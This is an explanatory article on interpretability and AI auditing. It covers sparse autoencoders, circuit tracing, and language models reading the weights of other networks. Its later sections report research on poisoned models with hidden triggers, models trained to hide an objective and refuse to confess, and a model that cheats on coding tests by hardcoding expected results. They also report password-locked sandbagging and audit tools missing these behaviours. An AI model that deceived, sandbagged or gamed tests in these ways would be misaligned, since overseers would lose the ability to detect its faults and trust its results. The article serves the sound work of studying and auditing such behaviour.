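A weight's effect also depends on the text. In the earlier MLP example, the neuron with the key (1, −1) added nothing for the input (1, 2). For the input (2, 1), its match is 2 − 1 = 1, so it adds its value in full, and the weights in that value affect the output. The effect of the weights in attention also varies with the text.

Texts that activate the same neuron can also seem unrelated even when it responds to them for the same reason. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the token "John" more likely both in a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate it could easily conclude that it responds to two separate topics, hacking and the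 Bible.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo superposition. It takes a model's activations, x, and rebuilds them from a small number of features:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, such as (1, 0) for Korean text, and each f is how strongly that feature is present, which is never negative. The vector b is a fixed starting point. Training adjusts the directions, and the weights that calculate the strengths, to minimise

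squared error of the reconstruction + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The second term is there because many combinations of features can produce the same activations. In the example, (0.5, 0.87) could mean Korean text and citation at strength 1 each, or both at strength 2 plus dialogue at strength 1. Both combinations rebuild the activations exactly, but the strengths add up to 2 in the first and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours the first, simpler one. Finding the exact answer is intractable in general for large problems, and a sparse autoencoder only approximates it.

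Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a model with one layer and 512 neurons. They recorded 8 billion sets of activations and trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features, but mostly analyzed one with 4,096. The features had no names, so the researchers had to look at the texts that activated each one. Training the autoencoders and interpreting their features both require running the model on a lot of text, and an autoencoder cannot find a feature that none of that text activates.

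The method also misses a lot. Researchers measure this loss by replacing a layer's activations with the reconstruction and testing how well the model still predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a single autoencoder usually left a model performing like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. OpenAI got a similarly poor result for GPT-4, which did no better with 16 million features replacing a single layer than it had after 10% of its pretraining.

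Arora and colleagues point to other problems. The part of a model's activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct has no interpretation, but it can still affect the output. One concept may split across several features. A general feature can also fail to activate where a more specific one activates instead, so a feature for words starting with "s" might not activate on "snake". An auditor who trusted the feature's label would then think the model had not represented the first letter.

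### Circuit tracing

In circuit tracing, researchers try to find the parts of a model involved in a behaviour and the connections between them, which a list of active features doesn't show. In one common version, they replace each MLP with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict the MLP's output from its input. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) did this throughout GPT-2, with two further kinds of transcoder for attention. Researchers can then estimate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. The resulting diagram describes the substitute model, so it may omit or misrepresent whatever the transcoders got wrong.

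Arora and colleagues avoided substitutes by tracing circuits through the model's own neurons. For pairs of sentences with singular and plural subjects, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to the gap between the scores of the two verb forms. They kept the neurons with the largest contributions and ran two tests:

- They fixed every other neuron at its average activation. If the circuit is sufficient, the model should still prefer the right verb.
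- They fixed the circuit at its average and left the rest alone. If nothing important is missing from the circuit, the preference should disappear.

A circuit of about 200 neurons did nearly perfectly on both tests, and it is roughly as small as the circuits that sparse autoencoders produce. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the MLP's output instead of the neurons' own values, which by itself made the circuits about 100 times larger.

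The researchers also traced how the model names the capital of the state that a given city is in, a task with a hidden intermediate step. They found small groups of neurons for steps such as identifying the city's state, and changing those neurons' activations changed the answer. Each explanation is useful but covers one narrow task that someone chose in advance. Circuit tracing requires running the model on examples of the task, so it is much better at explaining a known behaviour than at finding an unknown one.

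### Splitting the weights into simpler pieces

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders describe activations. Another approach breaks up the weight matrices themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each matrix W as a sum of simple pieces, each made from two vectors, u and v:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

For an input x, a piece measures how far x points along v and adds that much of u to the output. It works like a neuron with key v and value u, except that negative matches count too. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes this as reading one feature and writing another, and says each piece also needs a rule for which inputs it matters on.

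There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix, so Bushnaq and colleagues used training to find a helpful one. The pieces had to add up to the original weights, and as few of them as possible could matter for any given token. Removing or weakening the other pieces, in any combination, had to leave the output unchanged. During training, an algorithm searched for the most damaging combination, which made it harder to pass this test by luck.

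They tried this on a language model with four layers and 67 million weights, leaving out the matrices at the two ends that convert to and from tokens. They ended up with about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 mattered for each token. The last column below shows how far into its own pretraining the original model was when it had the same loss:

| What remained | Loss | Equivalent share of pretraining |
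|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Most of the drop in loss comes early in training and the remaining improvement takes much longer, so even the small gap between these losses represents a lot of training. By this measure, the important pieces leave out much of what the model learned. They still cover nearly the whole model, whereas the GPT-4 figure of 10% was for one layer. The comparison is rough because the two models are so different.

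The decomposition also failed a harder test, in which the researchers searched for damaging ways to weaken pieces that the method had marked as unimportant. They measured the effect with a score that is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical. The score was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320, so for now "unimportant" means only that a piece usually doesn't matter. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think perfect resistance is necessary, because some of these combinations of weakened pieces would almost never arise, but they expect better methods to resist more.

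The researchers could change the model's predictions of emoticons by editing a single piece by hand. But they could not find the pieces from the weights alone. They also needed a second network, which used the activations from running the model to estimate which pieces mattered for each token.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) is a partial exception. It uses a different decomposition on models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, and one variant recovers useful units from the weights alone. Of these tools, that variant comes closest to reading the weights directly, but testing whether a unit causes a particular behaviour still requires running the model.

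### Training models with mostly zero weights

Developers could train a model that is less tangled from the start, instead of untangling an ordinary one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small OpenAI models on Python code and, after each update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The circuits for 20 simple tasks were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

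One task was to close quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The researchers could follow the whole calculation. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Attention then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. These parts have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses nine of them.

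In another circuit, the model judged how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. This suggested that a long list would dilute the signal and lead to the wrong closing brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability, so a readable model can reveal weaknesses in others.

Understanding each circuit by hand took about a day of a researcher's work. Gao and colleagues also describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the leading models. They had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

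Most of the remaining weights are also hard to explain one at a time. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed a weight, collected the passages where this changed the predictions most, and had a language model write up to 100 rules for when the weight matters. They tested the best rule on new text. It had to account for at least three quarters of the weight's effect while applying to no more than half of the positions in the text. The table shows how many of the nonzero weights they sampled had a rule that reliably passed:

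| Model | Weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million weights | 0.4% |

Sparsity clearly helps, since the two story models differ mainly in how sparse they are. But even a weight that passes has only a description of when it matters, not an explanation of what it does.

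### The dispute over single neurons

Weights may be the wrong unit to start with. A neuron combines thousands of them, and researchers now disagree about whether most neurons are understandable on their own. Evidence from 2023 suggested they were not. Bricken and colleagues had neurons in their one-layer model rated for interpretability, and the median score was 0 out of 14. In an OpenAI project that year, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the project's least strict measure.

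In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view was mostly wrong. Cammarata had helped to establish the view with earlier research on image models, but now attributes it to poor tools and flaws in the design of those models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, roughly 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

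These figures depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as one concept that grew. A stricter judge might count two or three, and Cammarata accepts that such choices change the percentage.

Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in November by looking at what each neuron adds to the output. They used the Jacobian lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Its contribution also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts involved many neurons, but those neurons generally represented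 related concepts.

This result is compatible with much of the older evidence, because a neuron can respond to citations, dialogue and Korean text at different times while adding only one concept each time. The lens is also an approximation. It averages over many positions in text, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical follow-up, used a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In such a model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons were enough to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would activate on a given passage or a random one. The researchers concede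 that some neurons do mix unrelated concepts.

A reply from inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested how the first of these results varies across 23 open models. For each model, the study measured how many neurons had to remain active on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%:

| Family | Size of models | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion weights | 14,000 to 286,000 |
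| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons (21.5% instead of 37.9% in Gemma 3) but more neurons in total. The study also found that Goodfire had left out an expert that is active for every token. Including it raised the share that Goodfire's rule keeps from about 8% to 18%. These measurements weaken the claim that little of the network matters at any moment. They don't test Cammarata's figure of 90%, which inneratom-ai plans to check separately.

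The newer evidence makes it hard to argue that neurons are generally meaningless. But if the largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for each token, an investigator would still have a lot to piece together, even with clear labels. The labels also come from running the model on text, so they may not cover rare inputs. All this work used models with public weights, and testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings apply to those companies' unpublished designs, though at least some of them probably do.

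Neurons are already useful for comparing a fine-tuned model with its original, because each neuron keeps its place during fine-tuning. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that such comparisons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. A malicious trainer might still defeat inspection. Cryptographers have proved that, if certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution, such a trainer can hide a behaviour in some simple kinds of network where no efficient inspection of the weights will find it.

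## Using language models to read the weights of other networks

Interpretability researchers nearly always have to run a model to make sense of its weights. On 2 November 2026, four researchers at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) that a language model could sometimes interpret a network's weights without running it. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small network as plain text, and Astra correctly answered that the network played Breakout, a computer game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. In a separate experiment, Astra edited 0.016% of the weights in a small Qwen model, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

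In what the researchers called weight-space programming, a language model reads or writes another network's weights by reasoning about them, without the usual training. Other groups confirmed much of their work within weeks. They also found that the Breakout result depended heavily on the network's simple design, and that the Qwen result came mostly from fixing one known fault.

### Which experiments used only the weights

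Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objected that the MIT report mixed two techniques. In some experiments, Astra had only the raw numbers. In others, it wrote Python programs to analyse the weights, and sometimes it could run the network as well:

| Task | Weights | Python | Running the network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | No | No | 4 of 4 |
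| Name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | No | No | 3 of 3 |
| Repair a network that fails to drive a car over a jump | 172,000 | No | No, but Astra saw one recorded failure | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Write networks that play simple games | 20,000 | No | No | Beat networks trained for 100 million steps |
| Write a network that plays Go | 1.5 million | Yes | Up to 50 times | Beat trained networks |
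| Name the language a small text model learned | 7.2 million | Yes | No | 3 of 3 |
| Pick the more sycophantic of two Gemma 3 models | 270 million | Yes | No | Failed |
| Same, with attention patterns visible | 270 million | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Improve Qwen3.5 at mathematics | 800 million | Yes | Up to 50 times | 7.9% to 48.1% |
| Improve Gemma 3 at mathematics | 270 million | Yes | Up to 50 times | Failed |

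Astra read raw weights directly in only three of these experiments, on networks with at most 172,000 weights. All the experiments on language models used Python.

The sycophancy test is the closest to a real audit. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that Astra failed all four attempts from the weights alone, even with Python. When it could see where each model's attention went on texts Astra chose, it picked the right model in all three pairs, but random guessing would do that one time in eight.

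### Repeating the game test

A team at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, started a three-day replication the day after the MIT report. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) showed the four game networks to Astra and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, three times each. Both models named the right game 12 times out of 12. When the team shuffled the numbers within each matrix, keeping the values but changing their positions, both models' accuracy fell to chance. Their earlier answers must therefore have come from the weights, not from guessing which games researchers like to use.

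Weaker models do guess. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled networks, with a median confidence of 80%. A few successes can also be misleading. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) tried a 27-billion-weight model on three of the games, and it got all three right after about an hour on each. When Goworek and colleagues ran the same model 132 times, it was right 38% of the time, compared with 15% on shuffled weights.

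Language models have only recently become able to read the weights of other networks. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, gave the same answer, "Freeway", for 19 of 20 game networks. By July 2026, Opus 5 identified 28 of 29 networks correctly.

### Why the first layer gives so much away

Each game takes place on a grid of 10 by 10 squares. For every square, the network receives five numbers, which indicate whether it contains the player, a moving object, a reward and so on. The prompt told Astra which number was which. The first layer connects these inputs to 32 neurons, so it has

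10 × 10 × 5 × 32 = 16,000 weights,

or 93% of the whole network. Each of them belongs to a known square and a known kind of object.

Training leaves a visible pattern in these weights. The gradient for a first-layer weight is its input multiplied by the gradient at the neuron, so a weight whose input is always zero stays at its small starting value. In Breakout, the paddle only appears in the bottom row, so the weights that respond to it grow along that row and stay small everywhere else.

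Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, made the picture visible with three lines of Python. For each square and kind of object, the program combines the 32 weights into one strength:

strength = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²)

If each square had only three weights, a square the player often visits might have (0.3, −0.4, 1.2), which gives a strength of 1.3, while one the player never visits might have (0.02, −0.01, 0.02), which gives 0.03. Colouring the squares by strength produces a heatmap that shows the paddle's row at the bottom for Breakout and the maze corridors for Pac-Man. Goedecke thinks most people could name at least three of the four games from their heatmaps.

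Astra still had to find these patterns in a long list of numbers without running any code. It seems to be good at this in general. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) gave it a plain list of colour values from an image, without the image's width or height, and it guessed that the image was the jack of spades.

### New games: the layout but not the rules

A heatmap shows where things are, but not what the player's actions do. To find out whether Astra could read more than the layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the MIT report and asked about each one three times:

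| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| The player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it | A target on the bottom row, hazards to steer around, and an "up" action that does nothing | The spaceship fires the hazards |
| Whac-A-Mole | Nine holes in a square, some of them dangerous, and the name of the game | The player hits a mole by choosing the "do nothing" action |
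| A shooter that can move only along the middle row | The layout and, in one run of three, the fact that "up" and "down" fire shots | A missed shot comes back round the screen and can hit the player |

Astra was clearly reading the layout. The team had also trained a Whac-A-Mole network for a much shorter time, and it used only six of the nine holes. Astra identified exactly those six, though it labeled the game a treasure hunt. When the rules didn't match a familiar game, Astra tended to name one anyway. It labeled the asteroid game "Frogger" all three times, despite describing the layout almost perfectly. In these cases it missed the rules, which an auditor would most want to know, because a system is dangerous when it does the wrong thing, wherever its inputs are.

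### Networks that a language model wrote

Astra could also write game-playing networks from scratch. In the replication, its Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the MIT report. Networks written this way are much easier to read than trained ones. The MIT team's Breakout network has 20,486 weights, but only 815 are nonzero. Opus 5.5 and Astra each translated it into an ordinary Python program, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested.

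This works because Astra first designed a set of rules, such as moving the paddle to where the ball will land, and then converted them into weights. Training doesn't produce such tidy weights, and nearly all the weights in a trained network of this kind are nonzero. The method also does poorly on tasks that nobody can reduce to a few rules. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits were right 50% of the time, compared with 82% for comparing each image with the average image of each digit and 97% for ordinary training.

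### What the Qwen edit changed

Qwen3.5-0.8B tends to get stuck repeating the same few lines of reasoning, a problem described in its documentation. In the MIT experiment, 93% of its answers to MATH-500 reached the 32,768-token limit. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that Astra's prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem but did not suggest a remedy.

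In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) reconstructed the edit from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive passage of reasoning and a looping version of it. It ran Qwen on all eight and averaged the activations separately for the productive and looping texts. The difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1, is a direction u in which the activations move when the model loops.

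Each neuron in an MLP adds its value, w, to the running vector. If part of w points along u, the neuron pushes the model towards looping. Astra changed these values with the formula

new w = w − α(uᵀw)u

Suppose u is (1, 0) and a neuron's value is (0.2, 0.5). With α = 1, the new value is (0, 0.5), which no longer pushes towards looping. With α = 6, it is (−1, 0.5), which pushes away from looping five times as hard as the original value pushed towards it. Astra settled on α = 6 for 64 neurons in each of two layers. Each value has 1,024 entries, so the edit covered 64 × 2 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights.

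After the edit, only 33% of answers hit the token limit. The score on a test of following instructions also rose from 21% to 62%, which makes sense if the model had been looping there too. Gemma 3 270M rarely loops, and Astra could raise its mathematics score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent test in which the unedited Qwen model scored 44% to 52% with its long reasoning mode off, the default setting. The edit therefore let the model finish its answers, but there is little sign that it made the model better at mathematics.

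Goedecke argues that a competent human researcher would have done the same thing. The method closely resembles activation steering, in which researchers shift a model's activations in a chosen direction while it runs. Barry also matched the result with a standard optimisation method that chooses which neurons to change and by how much. The resulting edit changed about 16,300 weights and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test.

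The result is still nontrivial because Astra found the fault, devised a remedy and tested it with little human help, though it did so by experiment. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the successful attempt involved 80 Python runs and took 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours of waiting during a service outage.

### Looking for a poisoned model

Takehi and colleagues suggested that language models might audit other models without running them, but did not test the idea. Goworek and colleagues tested it by training small language models with the Olmo 3 design and 190 million weights. They poisoned some of these models with the attack Souly and colleagues had used, which makes a model write gibberish when a trigger word appears. Astra received a clean model and a poisoned one as text files and had to say which was poisoned. It could read the files but not run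 any code.

In a harder test, it compared adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. Two harmless adapters made Qwen3.5-0.8B talk as if to a child or sound gloomy, and two malicious ones made it lie or run a scam. The last test used adapters with a hidden trigger.

| Bad model in the pair | Astra | Qwen3.8-27B, completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 23 of 28 |
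| Poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 | 8 of 21 |
| Malicious adapter | 23 of 32 | 14 of 32 |
| Adapter with a hidden trigger | 30 of 64 | No better than chance |

The second row is weak evidence, because guessing would get at least 7 out of 10 right about 17% of the time. Guessing would get at least 23 out of 32 right only about 1% of the time, but those 32 tests reused the same four adapters, so one recognizable oddity in a single adapter could explain many of the correct answers.

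Astra never correctly identified a trigger or described what a bad model would do. In all ten runs on the model poisoned during training, it gave the same evidence that training had clearly changed the input vectors of a few placeholder tokens, which hardly ever occur in ordinary text. In the clean model, the same vectors still looked like random starting values. Astra identified these tokens as the trigger, but the attack had drawn its gibberish from the whole vocabulary, including placeholders, so training on that gibberish had probably changed the vectors. An attacker who used only common words might well have left no such trace.

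The model poisoned afterwards was the clean model with a little extra training, so the two differed only by small changes spread across all the weights. Astra mostly pointed to the output weights for the token that ends a document and wrongly concluded that someone had trained the model to stop early. With the adapters, it focused on which layers had changed most, which gives little information about lying or scams.

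The test was also easier than a real audit, because Astra could rely on one model in each pair being bad and could compare it with the other. Since every pair contained a bad model, the results don't show how often Astra would wrongly flag a model when neither was bad.

### Familiar datasets

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested whether Opus 5.5 was reading weights or recognising well-known training data. The networks were image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. Opus was not given tools or the category names.

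The language model's arithmetic was often good. From stored averages close to 0.729, it calculated that one network had stopped training after about three updates. The training software keeps 90% of such an average at each update, and 0.9³ is 0.729. The model also identified networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal, because the output weights for the vehicles differed from those for the animals.

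Ahmed then renumbered one network's outputs, which doesn't change the calculation but puts the categories in an unfamiliar order. Opus still found the two groups, but it labelled the outputs as if they were in the standard order, calling those for automobiles and trucks deer and horses. It interpreted nine pairs of categories and got all of them wrong. It also mistook networks trained on photographs of fast food for CIFAR-10 networks. It described a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy as a classifier of animal photographs, and labelled the output for trees "frog".

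Most of these tests ran only once, and Astra might have done better. They still suggest that a correct name is poor evidence of understanding when the dataset is famous. Opus could find real structure in the numbers, but its interpretation of that structure came from prior knowledge.

### Networks that predict a patient's risk

A medical example tested whether access to the weights helped at all. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained networks on simulated patients to predict death after a type of brain haemorrhage. They planted an unusual pattern in the data, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value passes 6, and asked Astra to explain what each network computed. Astra worked from the weights without tools, or with Python and the weights, or with Python and only the network's predictions. The table shows how often it recovered the pattern, with a dash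 for combinations that Liu and Yang did not test:

| Weights in the network | Weights, no tools | Python and weights | Python and predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | – |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | – | – |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 11,009 | – | 6 of 6 | – |
| 38,401 | – | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Without tools, Astra was already unreliable on networks with 3,457 weights, about a fifth the size of the game networks. Naming a game takes little more than the picture in the first layer, but these patterns depend on how all the layers work together. When Astra could use Python, neither the network's size nor seeing the weights made a difference.

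The same held when Liu and Yang trained a network on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65. With Python, Astra found the affected group in all six runs, three with the weights and three without. A simple search program found it in under a second, but put the age boundary at 70 instead of 65. The program's designers knew what kind of group to look for, while Astra had to plan its own search.

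Access to predictions was enough here partly because each network had at most 20 inputs, which Astra could vary systematically. Astra could not try every possible phrase on a language model, so the result gives little evidence about whether predictions would be enough to find a hidden trigger.

### An early audit tool, or recognition of familiar patterns?

There is good evidence that language models can get real information from weights. They no longer succeed when the numbers are shuffled. Liu and Yang also rewrote the weights of two small networks without changing what the networks computed, and Astra found the same patterns at almost the same strength. In the MIT tests on small text models, Astra had no access to the first and last layers. When given Python, it still identified exactly which parts of attention copied earlier text, using a method that human researchers had published. Goworek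 and colleagues think such models could be useful in interpretability research, which involves a lot of repetitive inspection.

The sceptical reading fits the errors better. "Frogger", "frog" and the false trigger all began with a real pattern in the numbers, which the language model then explained with something familiar or plausible. An auditor could reasonably use such a tool to decide which of several models to test first. The auditor would need to check its explanations by other means, and if the tool found nothing, that would be no reason to trust a model.

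The networks in these tests were also tiny. The larger Olmo 3 has about 1.9 million times as many weights as the Breakout network and 168 times as many as the poisoned language models, and leading commercial models are bigger still. Even at 190 million weights, the auditor probably sees only a sample. Qwen3.8-27B's longest runs took in about 10 million tokens, but the two models it was comparing had 380 million weights in total. If every token had held a complete weight, it would have read less than 3% of them.

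## What auditors can find with and without access to the weights

Weights are useful to auditors mainly because they allow tests that a chat window doesn't, such as changing a model's activations or training it further. Few auditors would try to read a weights file directly. Auditors can run some of these tests without having the weights, and can answer some questions from the model's replies alone.

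### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access, which covers only outputs, from white-box access to the whole model. Grey-box access lies between them and includes some internal numbers. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code and records of how the developer built and tested the model. The table divides these levels further:

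| What the auditor gets | Tests it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Test questions, and attempts to provoke harmful answers by hand or by trial and error |
| Token probabilities | Searches for harmful prompts guided by small changes in probability |
| Activations | Lie detectors, sparse autoencoders and, if the auditor can also change the activations, steering |
| Weights | Attacks that use gradients, circuit tracing, comparisons of a model before and after further training |
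| The right to fine-tune | Searches for abilities that a model hides or that post-training has suppressed |
| Training data and records | Searches for test questions, copyrighted text or planted documents, and checks on the developer's decisions |

An auditor who has a model's weights can also see its output probabilities and activations and can fine-tune it, but does not get the training data. A developer can also grant these kinds of access separately. For example, OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an online service without giving them the weights. Casper and colleagues call access "de facto white-box" if auditors can run any test they like on a model but cannot copy it.

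### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues start from the fact that a model has far too many possible inputs to test them all. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, so their tests can reveal failures but can't rule them out. For example, the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned with 250 documents wrote gibberish only after a trigger phrase that a tester would be unlikely to guess.

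Output tests can also mislead. A developer who knows the test can train a model to pass it without fixing the underlying problem, and a model's explanation of its own decision may not match the calculation that produced the decision. The auditor also cannot tell from outputs alone whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter.

Auditors with access to the weights can run stronger tests. Gradients show which changes to an input would bring the model closer to failing, so auditors can search for failures more efficiently. Activations can provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Test conversations can only provide examples of pandering, but if no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, the model would have little basis for pandering. Fine-tuning can reveal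 abilities that post-training has suppressed. Training data and records can help trace a problem to its source.

Casper and colleagues conclude that rigorous audits need both white-box and thorough outside-the-box access, though having both doesn't guarantee rigour. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had.

Some of these premises are weaker than they look. A classifier might fail because it is a poor one. Casper and colleagues also note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from open-weight models. The attackers used gradients from those models to create prompts that also worked on the commercial models, so they never needed the commercial weights.

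Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), call black-box access the minimum an audit needs and emphasise its advantages. Output tests work on any kind of model and measure what the system does in practice. For example, they can detect failures like Grok's, which xAI blamed on instructions outside the weights. Cen and Alur leave open which audits need more than black-box access.

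### Searching for a hidden objective

One way to test these arguments is to train a model with a hidden objective and see which auditors can find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from its training process instead of what the scores were meant to measure, and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams found it. Goyal, Cen and Ho report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team that could only send inputs and read outputs did not.

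This supports Casper and colleagues' conclusion, but four teams are a small sample. The comparison also changed access to the weights and the training data together, so it can't show how much the training data contributed. Auditors who search the data may find the objective in the text that taught it to the model, in which case access to the weights may have added little.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which let them repeat the search thousands of times. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. They then trained all 56 models not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one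 for the rest. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, had ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using activations. In this tool, a second model wrote the openings of many texts, and the audited model continued them as plain documents, outside the chat format. This counts as black-box access, but it requires more control over the input than a chat window gives.

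Tools that used activations were less useful. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the agent was slightly less successful with these tools than with chat alone. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

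The agent often had useful evidence but failed to interpret it. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Another tool changed the activations to make models more honest. The models then often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

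Some black-box tools worked by getting the model to reveal what its training text was like. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When made to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with weaker training, while none of the tools that used activations helped.

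Even the best tool failed 42% of the time, which supports the premise that output tests can't rule out a problem. The results don't support the idea that more access always leads to better audits, though a stronger agent might make better use of activations. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours added by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training.

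### Models that hide their abilities

An auditor may also need to know whether a model is deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest organised by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three had odd but harmless behaviours, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to find out which models were sandbagging.

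The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are small classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. Output tests failed partly because the first team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's answers. The probes did better and flagged one sandbagger on many tests, but the harmless habits also triggered them.

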